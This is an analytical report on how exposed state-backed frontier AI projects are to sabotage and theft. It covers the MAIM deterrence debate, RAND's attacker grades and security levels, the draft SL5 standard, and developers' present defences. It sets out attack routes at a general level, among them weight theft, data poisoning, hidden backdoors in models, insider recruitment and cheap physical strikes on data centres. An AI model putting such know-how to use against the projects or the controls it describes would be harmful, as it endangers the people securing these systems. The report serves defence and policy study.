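# Cyber vulnerability of state-backed frontier AI projects and the prospects of AI-assisted hardening

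## What sabotage of an AI project means and why it matters

A frontier AI project is an effort to train the most capable AI models, including the chips, data centers, power, code, data and staff it needs. Sabotaging one means corrupting, delaying or destroying its work. Some security strategists expect the most advanced AI to shift power between states, perhaps drastically, and a state that fears a rival's project has a motive to sabotage it. Whether the sabotage would succeed depends largely on computer security, meaning how many ways into the project an attacker can find and how many of them the owner can close, perhaps with the help of AI.

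Training a model means running one very large calculation on thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. The result is a set of learned numbers called weights. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without paying for the chips or the research. This kind of theft leaves the owner with everything they had, while sabotage sets the owner back by stopping the work or making it go wrong. In general terms, an attacker could do the following to each part of a project.

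| Part of the project | Copy it | Corrupt it | Stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Take the finished model | Alter the model's behavior | Erase the weights and their backups |
| Code and research methods | Learn how the project works | Plant hidden faults | Lock or erase the systems that hold them |
| Training data | Take the collection | Add material that teaches the model something false or harmful | Erase it |
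| Chips | Steal the designs | Tamper with them before delivery | Block the supply, or destroy them |
| Data centers and power | Learn the layout | Make the equipment unreliable | Cut cables or grid connections, or bomb the site |
| Staff | Recruit informants | Recruit insiders who tamper | Threaten or kill researchers |

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an overview from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Delaney points out that a government could claim to have planted malicious code in a rival's training run without doing so. The rival might then hesitate to use its own model for military work, which is where a decisive advantage would have to come from. Theft can also make sabotage unnecessary, because a state that keeps stealing the leader's weights may never fall far enough behind to need an attack. Delaney adds, however, that a state with far fewer chips might fail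 to keep up even with the same models.

### Flaws, fixes and gaps

An ordinary phone can illustrate most of the security terms that matter here. Suppose the program that displays pictures mishandles a certain kind of malformed image, so that a stranger who sends one can take over the phone. This mistake is a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker can use. Until the manufacturer learns about it, it is also a zero-day, so called because the people who could fix it have had zero days to do so. The manufacturer then writes a patch, a small change to the program that fixes the flaw, and sends it to every phone. If the owner puts off installing the patch for three weeks, those three weeks are the patch gap. This period can be more dangerous than the time before the patch, because anyone who studies the patch can work out where the flaw was.

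A phone that is never connected to any network is air-gapped. A malicious picture can no longer reach it by message, but can still arrive on a memory card that somebody plugs in, and the owner can no longer use the phone to make calls or send messages. A frontier project faces the same tradeoff on a larger scale, because researchers have to move code, data and models around to do their work.

An attacker who breaks in over a network usually needs a flaw that the defender has either missed or not yet patched. The other routes are stolen passwords and bribed employees, which patching does not stop. Automated vulnerability repair uses AI to find flaws, write fixes and test them with little human work. It is meant to address both missed and unpatched flaws, but attackers can also use AI to find flaws.

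### The claim that sabotage is easy

The present dispute began in March 2025 with the publication of "Superintelligence Strategy" by Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. Superintelligence here means AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain. The core argument, as summarized in the center's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, is that a state that builds superintelligence will either keep control of it and be able to undermine its rivals' security, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Rivals lose either way, so they would threaten or carry out preventive sabotage. The three argued that because sabotage is relatively easy, someone will disable any bid for AI dominance. They named the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after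 the mutual assured destruction (MAD) of nuclear strategy.

Delaney breaks the argument into three premises, with the United States in the lead and China as its rival (the roles could be swapped, and Russia could stand in for China). The premises are that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence, that China therefore attacks the American project, and that the United States backs down rather than risk a world war. Delaney counts the second premise as true only if the attacks delay American AI development by at least six months. This threshold is useful because no government would give up a bid for dominance to avoid a weekend's delay.

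Why think that sabotage could clear such a bar? Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, offer four reasons in a reply to critics:

1. Frontier training needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers so large and hot that their owners cannot easily put them underground.
2. Security at most AI companies is lax, which leaves their information open to well-resourced states.
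3. The supply chains for the best chips are fragile enough that a powerful state could block them for months or years.
4. Repairing all this would take time and effort that the project needs in order to stay competitive.

The first three reasons describe the industry as it stood in 2025, so the essay concludes only that "Modern AI development is currently vulnerable to state sabotage." It argues from general features of the industry and reports no test of how much damage an attack would do. The fourth reason extends the claim into the future. No project stops to secure itself, because it would fall behind any project that did not.

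Whether sabotage works also depends on timing. Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", meaning fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors. They say most projections have this process taking months to years to reach superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act. If it took days or weeks, as one of their critics suggests, sabotage might come too late even if the defenses were weak.

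However, a state that considers an AI project essential to its survival can spend far more on protecting it than a company would. AI that finds and fixes software flaws may also remove the openings attackers need.

### The escalation ladder

The 2025 paper does not picture a rival going straight to missiles. It describes an escalation ladder, a sequence of steps in rising order of severity:

1. **Espionage.** The rival watches the project and learns how far it has come.
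2. **Covert cyberattack.** The rival quietly degrades the work, and the owner may take the damage for ordinary faults.
3. **Overt cyberattack.** The rival disables systems in a way that the owner is bound to notice.
4. **Kinetic attack.** The rival uses physical force against data centers or the power that feeds them.
5. **Wider hostilities.** The conflict spreads beyond AI.

Delaney's own list is more detailed at the violent end. It places deniable physical damage, such as hiring local criminals to cut fiber-optic cables, and then the assassination of leading researchers between cyberattacks and conventional missiles. Tactical nuclear strikes come above conventional missiles, followed by nuclear detonations high in the atmosphere, whose electromagnetic pulse would wreck electronics across much of a continent. Delaney expects the likelihood to fall steeply as the attacks escalate.

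Escalating gradually lets a rival send a warning and leaves time to negotiate before the later steps. Nobody has drawn an agreed line that an AI project must not cross, so a rival can use a small attack to signal that it thinks the project is close to one. Delaney makes this point, as do Hendrycks and Khoja.

Governments also regard the lower steps differently from the upper ones. Delaney observes that states already hack each other routinely, while a missile strike on a rival's civilian AI project lies far outside current norms. If a project's owner blocks the cyber steps, a frightened rival has to choose between accepting the project and using physical force. Delaney concludes that anyone who prefers a MAIM standoff to a race should not pursue Security Level 5 (SL5), the level of protection meant to thwart the most cyber-capable states, because rivals who can still get in over the network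 have less reason to bomb.

### Denial and punishment

Deterrence theorists distinguish denial, which makes an act likely to fail, as a good safe does for burglary, from punishment, which threatens a penalty that outweighs the gains, such as prison. In a contest over AI, both sides are trying to deter something, so it is easy to confuse who is denying what to whom.

A rival that threatens sabotage is attempting deterrence by denial, which means discouraging a state from pursuing an AI project by convincing it that the project will not work. Hendrycks and Khoja contrast mutual assured destruction (MAD), which relies on retaliation after an attack, with mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), which relies on disabling a project before it succeeds. They argue that MAIM therefore does not require anyone to prove who carried out the sabotage, since a project that is likely to fail is a bad investment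 whoever sabotages it.

The owner can deter the saboteur by denial, with strong defenses, or by punishment, with a threat to strike back. Punishment depends heavily on proof of who did it, because a government cannot credibly threaten an attacker it cannot identify.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organization RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, object that the threat of denial may not deter a project, because halting it leaves its owner about as badly off as having it sabotaged, so the owner may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that even a determined racer would have to spend money on hardening the project and would have less left for research. That reply holds only as long as hardening is expensive, and cheap automated repair would change that, at least for software. Other critiques, including Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* and the Machine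 Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM*, question the likeness to MAD or whether sabotage can deny progress at all.

### Two meanings of "last resort"

People can agree that deterrence should be a last resort in AI and have opposite policies in mind.

On one reading, the threat of sabotage backs up an agreement in which two governments limit AI development and inspect each other's data centers. Each keeps the means to disable the other's project in case the agreement fails. Hendrycks and Khoja think that wary states are unlikely to accept a voluntary halt without "a robust mechanism to detect and deny violations". This arrangement requires both projects to stay vulnerable, so one of MAIM's proposals is that states avoid hardening their AI development in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation.

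The requirement is in tension with another part of the same strategy. The Center for AI Safety's summary also calls for developers to guard model weights like classified intelligence, so that terrorists cannot get them. A project would then need security that keeps out criminals but lets in a foreign intelligence service. That may be possible, since the two differ enormously in skill and money, but it is an unusual goal for a security team. The policy would also depend on a gap between strong and weak attackers that capable AI could narrow.

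On the other reading, the project's owner makes the threat. The owner hardens the project as far as possible and promises retaliation only for attacks its defenses cannot stop. For those who prefer an American race to a MAIM standoff, Delaney recommends hardening data centers in advance, investing in training that runs across many sites, and committing credibly to severe retaliation.

Against cyberattacks, a project has to rely mainly on its defenses, because a government's threat to go to war is believable only for rare and conspicuous attacks. Network intrusions are routine and their origin is often uncertain, so no government could convince anyone that it would go to war over each one. The threat is more believable for a missile strike on a data center, which everyone can see and which can usually be traced to its source.

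A project can also fall between the two. Its owner might shut out hackers almost completely but still have no defense against a missile. A rival could then still threaten the project, but only by the most dangerous means. The strategic effect of better software security therefore depends partly on which other kinds of attack remain possible.

### What counts as state-backed in late 2026

In this report, a state-backed project is a frontier AI project that a government runs, funds or protects as a national priority. American companies fit that definition only loosely at the end of 2026.

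The closest thing to a national AI project in the United States is the Genesis Mission, which President Donald Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. Its stated goal is to use AI to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade, rather than to train a frontier model for the state. According to the U.S. Department of Energy (2026), its consortium includes all 17 of the department's national laboratories and 41 industry, nonprofit and philanthropic organizations, and had secured more than $800 million in commitments by July 2026. The partners provide the money and computing power, so support for this government program is largely private. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the 24. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the mission "a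 different kind of government business partnership" (GovCIO Media, 2026).

The US government owns shares in several industries related to AI, but it is unclear whether it owns any in the AI companies themselves. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) reported that it holds shares in chipmakers, miners and quantum computing companies, and CTV News put its stake in the chipmaker Intel at roughly 10 percent. In July 2026 OpenAI was discussing a government stake of about 5 percent, but Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described those conversations as very preliminary.

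Protection is even looser. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House accord that Trump called "morally binding". It asks for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formalized industry self-regulation. Days later, Trump created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Its stated purposes include keeping America in the lead (*Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, Fortune, 2026).

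The task force adopted its charter on October 15 and has until about mid-February 2027 to settle how the government should handle the technology. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force will build a system for AI companies to give the government early warning of breaches and hacks, and that members discussed no new laws or rules at the first meeting. The system would alert officials after an intruder got in, but companies remain responsible for keeping intruders out.

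China's government is also tightening its oversight of AI. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats total state control as an open question in both countries that depends on how each government perceives the risk and whether AI advances suddenly. No frontier project is likely to have a state's full budget and security services behind it yet, and the companies that would presumably form the core of one are defending themselves as private firms.

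## Security standards written for attacks by states

Company security plans rarely consider a foreign intelligence service that has made the company its top target. The vocabulary for planning against such an attacker comes from a RAND (2024) report on protecting model weights from theft. RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government security officials and senior staff at AI companies, and compiled 38 attack vectors, or techniques that bring an attacker closer to the weights. Some are ordinary, such as guessing a password or exploiting an unpatched flaw. Others include planting an agent among job applicants, reading the faint signals that computers emit, and seizing the building with soldiers. The researchers included a technique if they found a real case of it, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that had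 never become public.

### Five grades of attacker

RAND sorts attacks into five grades by the people, time and money behind them, and each grade has a matching security level. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report, uses the same grades.

| Grade | People | Time | Budget up to | Typical attack | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
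| 1 | One person with limited expertise | Days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hacking | SL1 |
| 2 | One capable professional | Weeks | $10,000 | Opportunistic professional hacking | SL2 |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Months | $1 million | Organized crime, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
| 4 | 100 specialists with state support | A year | $10 million | A leading intelligence agency's standard operation | SL4 |
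| 5 | 1,000 specialists, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | A top state's highest priority | SL5 |

The same government can appear in more than one row, because the most capable states can mount over 100 grade 4 operations a year but only a handful at grade 5. The danger to a project therefore depends on how badly a rival wants to get in. A state that expected a rival's AI to cost it nearly all its power would presumably spend at the top grade, and might well go beyond $1 billion, which is modest next to the cost of the hardware it would be attacking. The budgets also leave out what a state already owns. RAND points out that states stockpile zero-days and reuse their tools, so each additional attack costs them far less than it would cost a newcomer.

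The researchers asked the experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely a single operation of each grade was to succeed with each technique, and used the ratings to decide which defenses belong at which level. Success meant getting closer to the weights, not necessarily reaching them. The experts had to consider whether the weakness would exist, whether the attacker could use it, and whether the attacker would accept the cost and risk. Most experts commented on a minority of the techniques, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so the published scores show roughly where opinion centered and are not true averages. The researchers then assigned each defense to the lowest level whose attacker scored above 1 on the technique it counters. Eight techniques were out of reach for the three weaker grades but feasible for states, so a company that plans only for criminals could overlook all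 eight.

SL1 and SL2 consist mostly of good ordinary practice. SL3 adds defenses against insiders, chiefly by reducing the number of people who can access the weights and the ways they can do so. SL4 enforces the rules in hardware instead of software at the most critical points. SL5 keeps the weights on a completely isolated network, except where the model is serving users. The number of independent layers of defense doubles from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Even so, RAND defines the first four levels as systems that can "likely" thwart their attackers, and SL5 as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them.

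RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security agencies. Its report warned that some measures could take years but did not estimate the total time. A summary of the essay *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* suggests that SL5 could take five years of research and development.

### Secrets that fit in a sentence

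The idea that made a frontier model better may fit in a few sentences, while the model's weights fill terabytes. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied how to protect such ideas, which they call algorithmic insights. These insights are valuable because better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. The researchers worked with 20 experts to identify 44 attack vectors, six of them specific to ideas. For example, an attacker can look over a researcher's shoulder or draw out a secret in friendly conversation.

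The main remedy is compartmentalization, or splitting up knowledge so that no one person holds all of it. At the highest level, nobody is allowed to work in two of the most sensitive compartments, all work on the protected ideas happens at approved sites, and staff face travel restrictions and may live on site. These rules are difficult for researchers, whose work often consists of combining ideas from different places.

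In a talk, *Security*, Thiergart (2025) noted that leaked methods also expose a company to better-informed sabotage. However, both RAND reports concentrate on theft, and the 2024 report explicitly leaves out integrity (keeping a model and its data unaltered) and availability (keeping the project running).

### The draft SL5 standard

Lisa Thiergart leads the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort that began in March 2025 and draws on about 100 technical specialists from AI companies, government and data center operators. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published version 0.1 of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March 2026. The standard adopts RAND's grade 5 attacker and adds integrity and availability to the goals. Its main example of a project that needs SL5 is a company close to fully automating AI research.

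The web edition of the SL5 Task Force's draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) was still version 0.1 after an update on June 4, with 43 controls in ten families. The draft covers only what a project must start years ahead, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. Later versions are meant to add the many ordinary controls found in existing government standards.

The network has an air-gapped outer zone that contains inner zones called weight enclaves. The outer zone can span several sites, but each link between them must pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one device does not compromise the link. The weight enclaves hold the most sensitive models and the machines that train and run them. Each enclave must fit inside a single facility.

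Only code that has passed testing and carries a cryptographic signature may run in an enclave. The signature no longer matches if anyone alters the code. People and AI systems therefore try out new code in the outer zone, in confined environments with few privileges.

The chips that train and run models, known as accelerators, must be secure even against the computers they are plugged into. An accelerator would decrypt data only inside the chip, deny the host computer access to its memory, and encrypt what it sends to neighboring chips. It would also prove to other machines which software it is running. Current products do not meet these requirements. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the host's processor to isolate their memory, and commercial security designs do not defend against physical attacks. Buyers have to request the missing features before a chip's design is final, which is one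 reason the draft starts with hardware.

Thiergart and colleagues take their building requirements from the American rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken barrier, generally without windows. Staff enter through pairs of interlocking doors and may not bring in wireless devices. Shielding stops the equipment's radio emissions from leaking out. The racks that hold the most sensitive models need 100 decibels of shielding, which cuts a signal's power by a factor of ten billion. The draft leaves open whether a weaker specification would be enough.

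Staff fall into five sensitivity levels. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modeled on the one for US government clearances, and the company also interviews staff at the top two levels and their references. It rescreens staff every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Monitoring increases with level, from periodic criminal-record checks to intensive observation of how people use the most sensitive systems. Only staff at the top level may enter protected areas unescorted, and two authorized people must always be present.

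A private company can vet people only through sources the law lets it consult, and California and Illinois law may also restrict how closely it can monitor employees. Thiergart and colleagues therefore raise the possibility of government involvement. In her 2025 talk, however, Thiergart called US clearance procedures too slow for the AI industry, which employs many foreigners in technical jobs that would be hard to refill.

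The government may soon give AI companies some help with vetting staff. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* describes a June 2026 presidential memorandum that lists "assisting with personnel vetting" among the things agencies can do for willing companies. The article also cites reporting that officials had suggested barring foreign employees from frontier models until the industry objected.

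Suppliers get similar scrutiny. A project must keep an inventory of them, hold their subcontractors to the same rules, inspect critical parts for tampering and counterfeits, and test a sample of accelerators before accepting delivery. Outside data also counts as a supply. The project holds it in a separate staging area while automated detectors look for material meant to corrupt a model, and people review what the detectors flag. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available detectors are not good enough against a sophisticated attacker.

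The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. Three of its open questions could change the design: whether private vetting is enough, whether anyone can reliably detect malicious data, and whether long-distance links can withstand attacks by a state. The draft already forbids direct network links between enclaves, so companies would have to move large amounts of data on encrypted drives. This could prevent them from training one model across several sites.

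Here the standard pulls against the multi-site training that Delaney recommends, because its rules against theft push the most valuable work into one building.

### What a bandwidth limit stops

The draft's last line of defense against theft is a physical cap on how fast data can leave an enclave. Suppose a model's weights take up 2 terabytes and the cap is 100 kilobytes a second. (The draft sets no figure, since the right one depends on the model and the threat.) The time needed to copy the weights out is

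2,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 100,000 bytes per second = 20,000,000 seconds, or about 231 days.

The calculation holds even if the thief has broken every other defense and nobody notices. It assumes that the thief can use the whole channel. If the project's own traffic fills nine-tenths of it, the theft takes more than six years. But a thief who could compress the model to a quarter of its size would need only 58 days. With a cap ten times higher, the thief could take the full model in 23 days.

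A limit of 100 kilobytes a second is generous for text, since it allows roughly 50 pages every second. The method depends on a model being much larger than its useful output. Thiergart and colleagues suggest shrinking the output further by processing results inside the enclave and sending out only what people need. The experts RAND consulted argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them incredibly useful and nearly painless, while others thought them ineffective and severely harmful to legitimate work.

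The cap does much less for algorithmic insights. A 10-kilobyte description of a training method gets out in a tenth of a second.

A cap on outbound data does almost nothing against sabotage. A saboteur needs to get something in, or already have someone inside, and the cap applies only to what goes out. An instruction to erase a model can be tiny, however large the model is. At most, the cap reduces how much an intruder can learn about the project before doing damage.

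### Controls that bear on sabotage

Other parts of the draft do protect integrity and availability, though not equally.

| Control | Against corruption | Against stoppage |
|---|---|---|
| Air gap | Blocks tampering from the internet | Blocks shutdown from the internet |
| Signed, tested code | Keeps unapproved changes out of the enclaves | Keeps out unapproved destructive programs |
| Checks on chip software at startup | Reveal altered software | Help only if altered software would cause the failure |
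| Approval by two people | Stops a lone insider from altering weights | Stops a lone insider from erasing them |
| Screening of outside data | Catches some harmful material | Does little |
| Inspection of hardware | Finds some tampered parts | Finds some parts likely to fail |
| More than one supplier | Limits the reach of one compromised supplier | Keeps parts coming if one supplier fails |
| Bandwidth cap | Does almost nothing | Does almost nothing |

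These controls also have limits. A signature shows that the right people approved a piece of code, but they may have approved a fault that a colleague hid well enough to pass the tests. The two-person rule covers only the actions that a project chooses to list.

Availability gets the least attention. The draft contains no plan for restoring a damaged training run, although the government standards that later versions will build on may partly fill that gap. Some measures against theft make stoppages worse. The encryption devices between sites cut the connection when they fail, which protects the data but halts the work, and the draft does not settle how to provide backups for them. At SL5, RAND would forbid staff to connect an outside device to the isolated network even to fix a critical fault, which would benefit a saboteur who had caused the fault.

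### Whether SL5 is worth its cost

Some writers on AI strategy object that SL5 is a daunting goal and arguably much less important than SL3 or SL4, which would keep out criminals, terrorists and most insiders. They have a good case for reaching the lower levels first. Far more people can mount a grade 3 attack than a grade 5 one, and a project cannot skip SL3 anyway, because each of RAND's levels includes everything below it.

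Developers have their own reasons to hesitate. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says the company might not be able to meet the highest security requirements alone, and cites RAND's conclusion that SL5 was not yet possible. Thiergart says that compartmentalizing information as secret government programs do would lower productivity at AI companies by a prohibitive amount, and that few top engineers would move to a data center in the desert. The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mostly agreed that strong protection was necessary and expensive, but disagreed about whether it was worth the expense for a given organization.

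Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 report, replies in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that a company's finances are the wrong basis for settling the matter, because the company bears only part of the harm from a break-in. For example, if a foreign state hides a backdoor in a model for use in wartime, the company's peacetime profits do not suffer. Like Hendrycks and Khoja, Nevo expects competition to discourage spending on security.

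Nevo therefore proposes a national sprint of two to three years, led by the White House, to develop the tools for SL5 whether or not anyone uses them immediately. The government would pay for small pilot sites that run models but do not train them from scratch, and then for full-scale data centers costing tens of billions of dollars. It would own these and operate them with private partners, much as it does the national laboratories.

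Nevo argues that having the option of Security Level 5 (SL5) does not in itself slow AI down. This is convincing for software tools and research, but less so for buildings and specialized chips, because someone has to order and pay for those years before knowing whether they are needed. But waiting is also risky. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, SL5 will probably not be ready before AI can automate AI research unless the effort speeds up.

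The threat of sabotage strengthens the case for SL5. A state that has already caught up has little reason to steal a rival's model, but Thiergart expects its incentive to sabotage the rival to grow steeply as AI research becomes automated. A delay of weeks or even days might then decide the contest. A project at SL3 would be fairly safe from criminals but still vulnerable to the attackers with the strongest motive to stop it. Some supporters of MAIM, however, want projects to remain vulnerable to such sabotage.

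### Expert judgment without a test

Nobody has publicly tested an SL5 facility against an attack, so the case for the standard still rests on expert opinion. Nevo wrote that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against a top state's priority operations. According to MATS, a research mentoring program, Thiergart's team is now building mock SL5 data centers with frontier developers.

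The experts' opinion is useful for finding what a project has overlooked. They agreed closely about ordinary network attacks and about what SL1 and SL2 should contain, and they had real cases of most of the attack techniques they listed. They can say with confidence, for example, that excellent software will not protect a project that has no defense against bribery.

These documents do not establish how likely SL5 is to hold. The feasibility scores assume that the victim is an average technology company with widely available defenses, so nobody has scored an attack on anything like an SL5 site. Experts also disagreed most about the top grade of attack. Some thought that RAND's SL3 measures would stop every attacker, and others that no system could seriously hinder a grade 5 operation. Public cases do not resolve this disagreement, because the national security experts said that the vast majority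 of the top-grade attacks they knew of had never become public. The agreement between the three documents is not independent confirmation, since Nevo worked on both RAND reports and the draft standard takes its definitions of the attacker and of SL5 from the first.

Nevo proposes that the National Security Agency, Cyber Command and the CIA attack important AI systems every quarter, using zero-days, physical break-ins and insiders' passwords. A successful attack would prove that a weakness exists, but a failed one would show much less, because a quarterly exercise cannot reproduce 1,000 specialists working for years. Most such tests would measure whether the attackers got in, whereas Delaney's threshold for effective sabotage is a six-month delay. To measure delay, the testers would have to damage a realistic copy of a project and time its recovery.

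## How well AI developers are protected today

A state-backed project would take over staff, software and data centers from companies that fall well short of SL5. Evidence about the size of this gap comes from interviews with insiders and former spies, the companies' own statements, and publicly known break-ins.

### Interviews with insiders and former operatives

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) concludes that China has "almost certainly" penetrated every frontier AI developer in the United States. The Harris brothers work at Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI security. Over 12 months they interviewed more than 100 specialists, including former special forces soldiers, people who had run hacking campaigns for governments, AI researchers and data center builders. In November 2024 they also toured a large AI data center with former special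 forces and intelligence personnel. They kept most of their sources anonymous and redacted many passages, but told TIME that the unredacted version had circulated in the White House (Perrigo, *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*).

Their main claims rest on very different amounts of evidence.

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| China has penetrated every leading American developer | The judgment of a former defense official, remarks by insiders, and some public cases of spying |
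| Two flaws together let someone reach and copy OpenAI's most valuable weights | One former OpenAI researcher |
| A $20,000 strike could disable a $2 billion data center for at least six months | One former special forces operator on the cost, and the site's security lead on the repair time |
| Existing data centers probably cannot reach SL5 | Several specialists in AI, physical and personnel security |
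| Attackers stole intellectual property from one AI data center and failed to disable another | Conversations with national security officials and data center operators |

The claim about China is the broadest, but Harris and Harris name no stolen model and no active spy. They also advise readers to assume that China knows all of the American companies' algorithmic secrets, which is a sensible assumption for someone designing defenses but not a finding.

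Their sources have a slant too. Former attackers made their careers by finding ways in, and employees who left a company unhappy may be readier to criticize it. Harris and Harris themselves want the government to start building secure data centers immediately, and they want any national project to work with intelligence operations that disrupt rival projects. Bleak findings help that case. (Perrigo calls the tone hawkish but notes that the brothers do not argue for or against launching a national project.)

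Still, a simple argument supports their general view. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, pointed out to Perrigo that criminal gangs had already hacked into the intellectual property of Nvidia, the leading AI chip designer. China's intelligence services are far more capable than those gangs, so they can presumably get in too.

The two OpenAI flaws are harder to judge. The former researcher said that OpenAI had known about them for months without acting, but did not know whether it had since fixed them. OpenAI told TIME that the claims "appear outdated", but did not say what had changed. Both accounts could be right. Harris and Harris report that security at the leading developers had improved somewhat over the previous year, though not nearly enough to stop a state.

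### The $20,000 attack

The $20,000 figure is for a physical strike on a data center, not a hack. The former operator said that an attacker who already had the necessary parts could destroy a key component for less than $20,000. When Harris and Harris asked the site's security lead how long recovery would take, the lead answered, "A year? Six months at least." They estimated from these two remarks that a $20,000 to $30,000 attack could disable a $2 billion facility for more than six months.

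Nobody has tested this estimate. The cost figure seems to cover only equipment, and a state would also have to scout the site, train a team and accept the risk of retaliation. The strike would destroy one component and leave the rest of the $2 billion site idle but mostly intact. The long repair time is still plausible, because many critical components are on back-order for years. Harris and Harris add that simple, cheap additions would block the cheapest versions of the attack, so the estimate applies to a site that nobody has tried to protect against such an attack.

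The Harris brothers' doubts about retrofitting matter more for a project that hopes to harden its defenses with AI. One expert told them that even Security Level 4 (SL4) would take at least 18 months to two years and a massive investment, and that SL5 would almost certainly need new buildings. Shielding against leaked signals, for example, depends on choices made when a building is designed. Edouard Harris told Perrigo that dozens of sites could end up as "stranded assets". But the brothers also say that a project launched in a hurry would have to retrofit key facilities, and they want the government to fund experimental retrofits.

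AI that repairs software can do little about walls, wiring or suspect parts. Harris and Harris give the example of the small chips that monitor servers and keep running even when the servers are off. One Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes about 70 percent of these chips, and Harris and Harris expect China to try to compromise it. AI might find flaws in the chips' software, but it would not make their supplier trustworthy.

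Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) interviewed more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society for *AI Security Priorities*. The improvement to AI security that the interviewees rated most important was a national strategy to deter foreign states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets. Gekker and colleagues write that AI developers face state threats that no company can handle alone.

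Several of these researchers work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers, and they disclose that the company could profit if people follow their advice. RAND had independent reviewers look for signs that this had influenced the study. The study also shares authors with RAND's earlier reports.

### Which attackers the developers expect to stop

Anthropic is unusually specific about the limits of its security. In its February 2026 risk report, it says that most attackers would find it difficult to steal the weights of its more capable models, "excluding sophisticated insiders and attackers with nation-state backing". These models fall under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, which it designed to protect against attackers other than states. The standard therefore does not cover roughly the top two of RAND's five grades of attacker.

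The position was much the same six months later. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentary on the company's next report, lists criminals, activist hackers and corporate spies as the attackers that ASL-3 covers. The standard still excludes sophisticated insiders and state attackers that combine several new zero-days. According to the commentary, Anthropic says no frontier developer currently meets the higher standard that would cover them.

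Anthropic's admission about itself is credible because the company gains nothing by looking weak to its customers. Its claim about competitors deserves less weight, because it cannot inspect their systems and its own failure is less embarrassing if they share it. But the claim is consistent with what RAND's experts thought about SL5.

The commentary describes ten of Anthropic's protections for model weights, including a limit on outbound data, two-person approval for access, and a list of permitted programs. Anthropic redacted the caveats on six of the ten, so outsiders cannot tell how complete those protections are.

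Anthropic expects protecting its models to get harder. The company keeps adding computing sites, some with weaker security than others, and AI improves attackers' abilities faster than companies improve their defenses. The motive for theft also grows as the company blocks easier ways of copying or misusing its models. In response, Anthropic has set itself public but nonbinding goals. They include "moonshot" research into unprecedented levels of security and a largely automated way of attacking its own systems that finds more vulnerabilities than the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty program do.

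In its statements, OpenAI describes its security measures but doesn't say which attackers it expects them to stop. In 2025 it responded to the Gladstone findings by citing a "rigorous security program" under a board committee. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it promised stronger isolation for its test environments, less internet access and tighter control over weights. These measures may all help, but they can't be compared with Anthropic's admission to determine which company is safer.

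### Insiders and suppliers

In the clearest case of theft, a former Google engineer stole AI trade secrets and passed them to Chinese companies. Harris and Harris cite the case from US Justice Department documents. The engineer was an insider with legitimate access to Google's systems, so patching would not have helped.

States also target the companies that developers rely on. In another theft that Harris and Harris cite, Chinese state-backed hackers obtained a cryptographic key from Microsoft and used it to read sensitive data on its cloud servers. A developer that rents computers from a cloud provider also depends on the provider's security, which the developer can do little to fix.

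In April 2026 Anthropic learned that contractors at companies that label its training data had gained access to models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, then among its most capable. The contractors had exploited a flaw in a data collection platform. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that they could access Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of finding out. The contractors took no weights or customer data, so this was unauthorized use of a model rather than sabotage or theft in the sense used here.

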